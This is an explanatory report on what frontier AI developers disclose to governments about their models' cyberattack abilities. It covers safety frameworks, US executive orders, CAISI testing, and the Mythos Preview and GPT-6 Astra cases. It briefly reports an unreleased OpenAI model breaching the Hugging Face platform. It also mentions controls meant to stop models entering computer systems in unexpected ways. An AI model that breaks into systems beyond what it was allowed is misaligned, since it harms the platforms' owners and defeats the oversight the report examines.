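# What AI developers tell governments about their models' cyberattack capabilities

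## What is disclosed, to whom, and how the practice began

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Since 2023 their developers have promised to share information about this ability with governments, and in some cases the law has required them to. The arrangements range from an obligation to hand over test results on a fixed schedule to little more than an intention to talk.

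A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. A dual-use cyber capability is a model's ability to find or exploit software flaws, or to carry out steps of a network attack. It is called dual-use because it helps defenders as well as attackers. Before a security team repairs its own system, it does much of the same work as an attacker. It has to find the flaw, and it often writes a working exploit to prove that the flaw matters.

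It is hard to make a model better at fixing software flaws without also making it better at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview by its developer, the US company Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to break into software, and that the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. One test measured how often a model could build a working exploit from flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A government that judged models by their stated purpose, or by the previous model's results, would have missed the change.

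Early notice matters because vulnerabilities take a long time to fix. When Anthropic published those results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because people had to check the serious reports before passing them on. A government that hears of a model in advance can press hospitals, banks and power companies to prepare, and can have its own systems searched for flaws. It has less chance to do this after the model is released. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that sells access through its own servers can cut a customer off, but cannot retrieve an exploit the customer has already obtained.

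In the long run, language models may help defenders at least as much as attackers. Carlini and colleagues compare them with fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input to see what breaks it. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, and they are now a standard part of defence. The comparison comes from a company with a model to sell, and it may be too optimistic. Even if it holds, the transition is dangerous, and what a government can do about it depends heavily on when it learns of the model.

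### What a developer can disclose

A developer can disclose a model's capabilities, meaning which attacks it can carry out, how reliably, and with how much human help. The developer can separately disclose the safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests or checks on who may have an account. The two need separate reports because one model can have several sets of safeguards. In an October 2026 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered vetted security professionals three tiers of access to its strongest models, with fewer blocking filters than ordinary customers face. A government that tested only the public version would have a poor idea of what the most trusted customers can do.

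An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, a defined kind of harm. For example, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), China had used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. Unlike capability tests, which concern what could happen, an incident report covers actual events and often shows where the safeguards failed.

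Last, a developer can disclose a software flaw that its model has found. It normally tells the software's maintainers first, since only they can repair it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched the flaw before the company described it in public. For flaws not yet repaired, Carlini and colleagues published only cryptographic hashes, which let a developer prove later which documents it held without revealing their contents now. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself once the disclosure process ended, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the affected party. A government that receives such a report learns that one product needs a patch, but not how many more flaws the model could find or who else can use the model.

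### Comparing one arrangement with another

Five questions make it possible to compare a statute with a press release:

- What triggers the disclosure? It may be the computing power used in training, a measured capability, a planned release or an incident. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a developer or government says extra steps, such as notification, apply.
- What must the developer tell? The answer can run from a bare notice that a model exists to full test results, or to use of the model itself.
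- Who receives it? A regulator, an intelligence agency, a testing institute and the public can do very different things with the same facts.
- When does it arrive? Notice before training ends, before release and after release leave a government with different options.
- What follows from failure? The consequence may be a fine or prosecution, or only embarrassment.

The last question is whether a developer discloses because of a commitment, a duty or a habitual practice. A commitment is a promise that the law does not require, such as the one seven companies gave the White House in July 2023 to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities. A duty is a disclosure that the law does require, with a penalty for failure. The Commerce Department relied on legal powers of that kind in January 2024, when it sent AI developers a survey they had to answer. A habitual practice has no specific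 promise or legal requirement behind it. In April 2026 an Anthropic official told Axios that the company had been giving briefings on Mythos Preview to the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect US networks. The official cited no rule that required the briefings. A company can end such a practice without breaking a promise, and outsiders may never notice.

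Among the government recipients, the main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, determines which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability under Executive Order 14409. The National Cyber Director advises the US president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across agencies. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models by agreement with developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Some US states have their own authorities, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under state law.

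### Promises and a short-lived duty, 2023 to 2025

The practice began publicly on 21 July 2023, when seven companies agreed to a set of commitments with the Biden administration. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

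*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) gives the full text of the companies' commitments. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses. The tests were to give significant attention to how a model could aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", bearing in mind that the same abilities could serve defence. The language on telling governments was much softer. The companies would "work toward" sharing information about dangerous or emergent capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and would set up or join a forum for doing so. The text set no deadline and gave no agency a right to any particular result.

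The companies made a firmer promise to the public, to publish a report on their safety evaluations for every significant new public release within the scope of the commitments. The reports would include evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. The scope was narrow because promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

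A legal requirement followed within months. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large, broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model, because the definition depended on what the underlying model could do.

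Companies had to report to the federal government on their training plans, the security of their model weights and their red-team results. Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, they also had to include the results of any tests they had run of whether their models could find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them.

The definition was based on capability, but in practice computing power determined which models had to be reported. Until Commerce set other conditions, reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations (10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). A company can estimate a training run's size before it starts, so a government can learn that a model is coming before anyone knows what it can do. But computing power doesn't directly measure how well a model can attack networks,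 so the threshold would miss a smaller model with unusual cyber skills and include a large one with modest skills.

To compel answers, Commerce used the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. It sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. A White House fact sheet that month listed "AI safety test results" as the most important information developers now had to report. In September the department proposed quarterly reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Developers would notify it of relevant work, including work planned for the following six months, and would have 30 days to answer its detailed questions. A company that no longer met the criteria would keep filing until it had made seven quarterly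 reports with nothing to add.

The department said it wanted the information partly to counter models that foreign adversaries or criminals might misuse, and partly to learn which models US defence contractors could adopt. It would have treated every submission as confidential, so the public could not have seen what a company had reported or whether the report was complete. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned clients in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that failure to comply risked civil and criminal penalties. The scheme was more definite than the promises of 2023 on all five questions.

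The reporting requirement also depended on an executive order, which a president could revoke alone. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked that order, Executive Order 14110, along with dozens of others, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The revocation left intact the government's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act, but it cancelled the instruction to use that power on AI developers without replacing it.

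### Thresholds and testing agreements

In May 2024, while the US duty was still in force, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were based in the United States; the others included Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The UK government emphasised that, in the extreme case, companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

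The Seoul text was more specific than its 2023 predecessor about which governments should receive information. Under its seventh item, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories "should still share" details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain had co-hosted the summit, but the clause gave it no express claim to an American company's information about a model that might be used to attack British hospitals or banks. The companies also kept most of the discretion. They chose their own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and the text set no deadline for telling a government that a model had crossed one.

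Three months later, on 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was housed in NIST, a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. Pre-release access means that a government body tests the model itself before the developer releases it more widely, rather than relying only on a written account. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

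Testers with access to a model can try attacks that the developer never thought of or preferred to leave out, whereas a written report contains only the tests the developer chose to run. Still, the memoranda were commitments that Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding, and the announcement set no minimum period for testing. They applied to any "major new model", whether or not it met a threshold for cyber capability. They were the first US agreements of their type, and further testing agreements followed in 2026.

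### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in each of the leading operating systems and browsers. Anthropic instead gave it to 11 partner companies, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws first. It called the scheme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. These organisations were trusted partners, a term for those a developer or government chooses to receive a model before general release, usually to strengthen their defences.

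The model's ability to build exploits weighed more heavily in that decision than the number of flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and join them into a complete one. In one case it chained several vulnerabilities in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. Users also needed less expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

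When Anthropic published these claims, readers had to take its word for nearly all of them, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet and the company withheld their details. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. That is respectable support, but Anthropic had hired the contractors, and they checked only a small part of the "thousands". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so it is not quite accurate to say that Anthropic cancelled a launch.

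The announcement gave governments several reasons to pay more attention to the subject. The flaws were in software that their own agencies and essential services use every day. A private company had decided who would get the first chance to repair them, and it was no longer subject to the federal rule that would have required it to share its test results. Anthropic reported "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but that description did not show what the officials had received or when. The company official who described the briefings to CISA and Commerce would not say whether Anthropic had also briefed the Pentagon, with which it had been feuding for months.

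Graham expected other companies to release models of similar power within six to 18 months, and a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising one for a small group of companies. Anthropic's restraint could give defenders only that much time, and it did not oblige the next developer to brief anyone.

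## What each developer has promised to tell governments

Anthropic voluntarily held back Mythos Preview and briefed US officials on it. A company makes its advance promises in its safety framework, a public document that sets out which model abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model develops them.

Whether a company has broken a promise depends on how the promise was worded. A company that writes that it "will" notify an agency breaks its promise if it doesn't. One that writes "aim to" can fail to notify the agency and still say that it tried, and one that writes "may" has not committed to anything. A promise to share results "as appropriate" is not much stronger than "may", because the company decides when sharing is appropriate.

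### Where the cyber thresholds lie

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest definitions, with two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can run, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when a user supplies only a broad goal.

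OpenAI reserves this scheme for "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test scores alongside other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. An outsider with the same scores might reach a different answer but could not prove OpenAI wrong.

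Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to increase the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google doesn't quantify "severe". It also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the main one to give its staff some warning.

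Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes rather than model abilities. Staff, sometimes with help from outside experts, work out how an attacker could cause such an outcome, then assess whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of those scenarios. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, usually after tests on a version of the model without safeguards.

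Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, models that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. The absence is surprising because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview three months earlier over what it could do to other people's software. The policy's changelog mentions no cyber threshold in any update after the February 2026 rewrite, so the policy apparently had none in April either, and Anthropic's decision to restrict the model did not rest on one.

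Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published to meet a California law, sorts models into capability tiers for several risks, including cyber offence. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its highest cyber tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word but counts much smaller harms, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

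xAI, the AI business of SpaceX, treats offensive cyber ability as one of the "dual-use capabilities" it evaluates, according to the framework that xAI (2026) issued on 30 June. Its approach in the previous year's version was to identify the critical steps in a major attack and put several layers of safeguards in the way of each. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is meant to pick out highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, and it leaves weaker models to the company's general AI governance. Microsoft expects to revise the framework "significantly over time".

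### What a company owes a government when a model crosses the line

Google makes the clearest link between a capability threshold and informing governments. If it assesses that a model has reached a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it says "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where sharing helps to make frontier AI safer. The information "may include" the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the tests, and the company's plans to reduce the risk.

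The conditions greatly weaken the promise. Google must first decide that the model has crossed the threshold, then that its own safeguards have not dealt with the risk, and then that telling a government would help. A company that trusts its safeguards would never have to tell a government anything under this clause. But a government may want to know about a dangerous model even if the developer has protected it well, because safeguards fail and thieves can steal model weights. The clause also has no deadline.

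Google's internal reviewers can skip the assessment for a small external release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if they would accept the remaining risk even for a model that had reached the threshold. This exception matters because trusted partners may be the first people outside a developer to use a model with strong cyber skills, as in Project Glasswing, though that release was larger. A government might want to hear about such a model before they use it.

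OpenAI's framework requires internal controls when a model reaches a cyber threshold, but it does not require the company to notify governments. At the High level, OpenAI must have stronger security and safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI takes in feedback from the US government "where appropriate" when it decides which risks to track. For nuclear and radiological risks, it would also strengthen its safeguards in consultation with US officials, but it made no such promise for cyberattacks. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, advised OpenAI to add a "commitment to notify authorities when risk thresholds are crossed".

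For major deployments, OpenAI does promise the public that it "will release" the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead. For a model beyond the High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. Governments can read this too, but OpenAI may redact or summarise it to protect safety or its intellectual property. It also comes out with the model, so it would be of little use to an agency that wanted to patch its systems before the release.

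Anthropic also relies on publication. It "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released to the public and some it uses only internally. An internal model is included if it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports, but greater cyber skill alone is not enough. Anthropic's only firm promise to share something with policymakers concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and pass on its recommendations for early detection and response.

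Anthropic promises less on its own than it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is reasonable for pausing, which can lose a company its lead, but much weaker for notifying a government, since a company can send test results to an agency and go on training. The main risks of notification are that the results leak or that officials object to a release. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law under which developers would answer to a government agency with the power to act on their test results, including results on offensive cyber operations. The proposal would require more on cyber than Anthropic had promised in its own scaling policy.

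Meta's promise to inform authorities covers its internal use of models and isn't tied to a threshold. The company says it will regularly assess the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally and, "as appropriate, provide relevant authorities with a summary". It "will also provide expedited updates" if it finds an unprecedentedly rapid increase in a relevant capability, and the framework covers cybersecurity. Governments could receive this information well before a release, since companies often use a new model internally while still testing it. However, Meta decides what counts as unprecedented, and "as appropriate" lets it withhold the regular summary without breaking its promise.

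xAI (2025) wrote in its framework that it "works with a variety of governmental bodies". This sentence describes a current activity but does not specify what xAI would have to disclose in the future, and an agency could not cite it to demand a test result.

Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China both signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework, but they appear to have promised governments little else. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, listed twelve companies that had published a framework by late 2025. The list included G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea, but not Mistral, Zhipu or any other Chinese developer. Mistral and Zhipu may still have policies, but because neither is listed, the Seoul text is the best guide to what they have promised governments. Under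 its clause on sensitive details, each company judges what to tell its home government, which for Zhipu is China's.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Does crossing it trigger notice to a government? | Which government | What the company shares, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High and Critical | No; it triggers safeguards and, at Critical, a halt | None for cyber | "Will release" results and reasoning to the public with major deployments |
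| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Three tiers; the highest matches Critical | No; legally reportable incidents do | "Appropriate authorities" | "Will gather" details of the incident for a report within the legal deadline |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | None | No | "Policymakers", for new chemical and biological threats only | "Will publish" Risk Reports every three to six months |
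| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Only if the risk is unmitigated and material: "aim to share" | "Appropriate government authorities" | "May include" model details, test results and mitigation plans; no deadline |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario | Notice follows from internal-use assessments instead, "as appropriate" | "Relevant authorities" | Summary of internal-use risks; "will" speed up updates after an unprecedented rise in capability |
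| Mistral and Zhipu.ai, Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Each company sets its own | "Should still share" sensitive details, "as appropriate" | Trusted actors, including home governments | Details too sensitive to publish; no deadline |

None of these companies names the agency it would tell about a dangerous cyber capability. "Relevant authorities" could mean CAISI, the NSA, UK AISI or all of them. A company can therefore choose whichever recipient is convenient, and an agency that receives nothing can't easily tell whether it should have been notified.

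A company can also change its promises without giving governments a say. The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online, together with the July revision, shows nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences, so outsiders can see what has changed. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

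### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

OpenAI had placed some models at the High level of its published cyber thresholds, but none at Critical. In early August 2026 its staff spent several days evaluating GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On the evening of 6 August they concluded that they "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and the company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

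In the announcement, OpenAI made one promise about governments, that it "will work with relevant government agencies" and selected AI safety organisations to test the model's capabilities. The wording is firm, but OpenAI did not name an agency, give a date or offer to hand over its own results. If even one agency tested the model, it would be hard to show that the company had broken the promise. A government can learn more from testing a model itself than from a written notice, if it has good enough access. But OpenAI described this testing as something it would do in the future, and the post does not show that any official heard of the finding before the public did.

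Most of the other steps were internal controls. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and monitored its actions during both training and testing. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. The framework prescribes a halt to all further development for a Critical model, but OpenAI had not yet formally classified Astra as Critical. The company might also argue that the new controls were the Critical standard the framework called for. Outsiders could not easily tell whether they were, because the April 2025 framework did not specify what that standard would contain.

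OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would "expect to further update" the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after the Astra announcement, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite also followed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by a different unreleased OpenAI model. Even if the revision came too late for Astra, OpenAI would not have broken a promise, because it had said only that it expected to make the update.

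On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, in a post titled *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it began a limited rollout to selected organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. Governments could learn of the classification and the rollout when the public did, but the Preparedness Framework did not call for separate notice to them at either step. They could get more detail only through the promised testing, other voluntary contacts or a legal duty to disclose.

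If Google had built Astra, the finding of 6 August would probably have met an alert threshold and triggered an internal response plan. The clause on telling governments would not yet have applied, because it requires an assessment that the model has reached the threshold, and "cannot rule out" falls short of that. By 1 September the model would almost certainly have been past Cyber uplift level 1, and Google would have had to decide whether the risk was still unmitigated. With controls like OpenAI's in place, it could have decided that the risk was mitigated and told governments nothing without breaching its framework. Before the rollout of 3 September, Google would have had to review the remaining risk internally and write a safety argument, but not notify a government.

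Meta's text would have called for more disclosure in August. Astra was already in internal use, and OpenAI described "significant advancements" in Astra's coding and cyber abilities. If Meta had judged such a rise unprecedentedly rapid, it would have had to send an expedited update, because its text uses the word "will". It might then have sent the authorities a regular summary, as appropriate. The formal designation would have added little to what the authorities should already have received. At general release, Meta would have published a preparedness report.

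Under Anthropic's policy, the cyber finding would not have required the company to notify a government at any of these steps. At general release, Anthropic would have had to publish an analysis of the model's risks if the model was significantly more capable than those it had already analysed. For an internal model, it must publish such an analysis within 30 days, but only if the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. A powerful coding model might well meet that test, in which case a government worried about its networks would have learned of the model from a report on those risks rather than on cyberattacks.

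The Seoul clause would have applied to Mistral or Zhipu. Either company could have told its home government what it considered appropriate, when it chose.

OpenAI's conduct in August was better than its framework required. It published its conclusion about an unreleased model within a day of reaching it, and none of the rival frameworks would clearly have required disclosure that fast. But attackers and foreign intelligence services could learn as much from the public post as the agency responsible for protecting hospitals could, and the post did not include the test results that agency would need. The next company in this position could say nothing for weeks without breaking any promise in its framework.

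### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers embed evaluators from independent organisations. Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not others followed. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same month to match the commitment.

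An evaluator who works inside a company may see results that never reach a published report. But the evaluators in these pledges are third parties, not government officials, so a government agency would learn what they found only if they published it or their terms allowed them to report to an agency. Under Anthropic's existing rules for outside review, for example, reviewers of a Risk Report receive a nearly complete version within a week of its going to the board, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company freely but may not disclose confidential information, including matters of national security, so they could not publish the confidential details of a dangerous cyber capability. Unless the embedded evaluators can report to a government, the pledges provide outside scrutiny but no disclosure to governments.

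Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September with President Trump. Microsoft did not sign it. The accord is voluntary and centres on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA, the Singapore broadcaster. Each company promised to set up its own team to check the safety of its models, and to engage an outside auditor, by 31 December 2026. By the same day the companies would announce how they planned to introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". They also "committed to having in place" minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The commitment to independent review was weaker. Each company "will aim to" have an independent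 committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, so missing that date would not break a promise.

These milestones are mainly internal controls. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The published milestones don't require the auditor to finish an audit by a given date or send the findings to an agency. The board committee reports within the company. The planned controls also deal with how models behave, not how well they can attack a network, and a model that obeys every instruction could still be very useful to a hacker.

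The December announcements will be public. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian newspaper report on the same meeting, describes them as a roadmap and timetable for technical controls in areas that include cyber and biological security. The companies agreed to coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Officials will be able to see what each company plans to control and by when, but a roadmap does not have to include test results.

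The meeting also let officials question the companies about their progress, although the milestones do not schedule further reports. According to the White House statement, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to current encryption "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government had evidently learned enough about those discoveries to assess them, through some channel that the accord's published milestones do not describe.

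## Government testing before release

Governments can test frontier models before release under three arrangements. In the United States, CAISI has agreements with individual developers, and Executive Order 14409 set up a separate process in which the NSA has the main role. In Britain, UK AISI has its own agreements. A government can't test an unreleased model until the developer hands it over, and none of these arrangements requires the developer to do so.

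### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI took over the memoranda that its predecessor signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

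Testing starts when a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model, often a version with reduced safeguards or none. The ordinary version may refuse to write an exploit, and a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard is blocking it.

CAISI's staff then run their tests, and evaluators from other agencies may join them. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which should let officials use knowledge of real attacks that they could not share with a company. Experts from across government give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Any changes a company makes to its product in response are voluntary. CAISI can test the model again after release.

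By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break down that total by company or type of risk, so the total does not show how many evaluations concerned cyberattacks. The announcement also set no minimum time for a test.

CAISI has far less money and computing power than the companies it tests, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji told CNN in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, two-thirds from Congress and the rest from a loan. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither the federal government nor the companies have to act on its findings.

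The unit has also had unstable leadership. In April the White House removed the unit's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job. His replacement resigned after a few months and the head of NIST became acting director, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a report on a news aggregation site. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

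### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The White House finalised the framework by 4 August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported in September that it was still unpublished. The order is therefore the best public guide to how the process works.

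Officials use a benchmark, a standard set of tests, to compare models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop it in consultation with White House officials and NIST, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training models to pass its tests and attackers from learning which skills worry the government most, but a company may not know the threshold for coverage. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

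The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but they cannot veto his decision. Section 3 does not mention CAISI, and its parent, NIST, is only consulted. CAISI may still do much of the work. While the White House was preparing its voluntary standards, Transformer reported that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role.

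A developer can ask the government to determine whether a model still under development is covered. If the developer doesn't ask, the government can't use section 3 to make it submit the model. The NSA could run its benchmark on a model already on sale, but by then it would be too late to give defenders early notice.

A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". This period precedes the release to trusted partners, which itself comes before the public release.

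Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for selected companies on 7 April and planned no general release. If the order had been in force, and the companies first received the model that day, the government could have had it from about 8 March. If the period of government access had instead been counted back from public release, it would never have begun.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA the model for only a week would be following the order as written. The order does not make clear what happens if a developer skips the trusted partners and releases a model straight to the public, because it defines the 30-day period as ending with the release to trusted partners.

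The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect the developer, since a dishonest official could do great damage by stealing an unreleased model. Because of them, what officials learn will also mostly stay secret.

Under the order, developers can "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners. Anthropic had chosen its own partners for Project Glasswing, and most of those it named were very large companies. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing its own partners might easily overlook such organisations. The order does not specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

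Under its final clause, Section 3 cannot be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Even if the NSA finds that a model is covered and that it is alarming, this section does not stop the developer from releasing it. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls the administration imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

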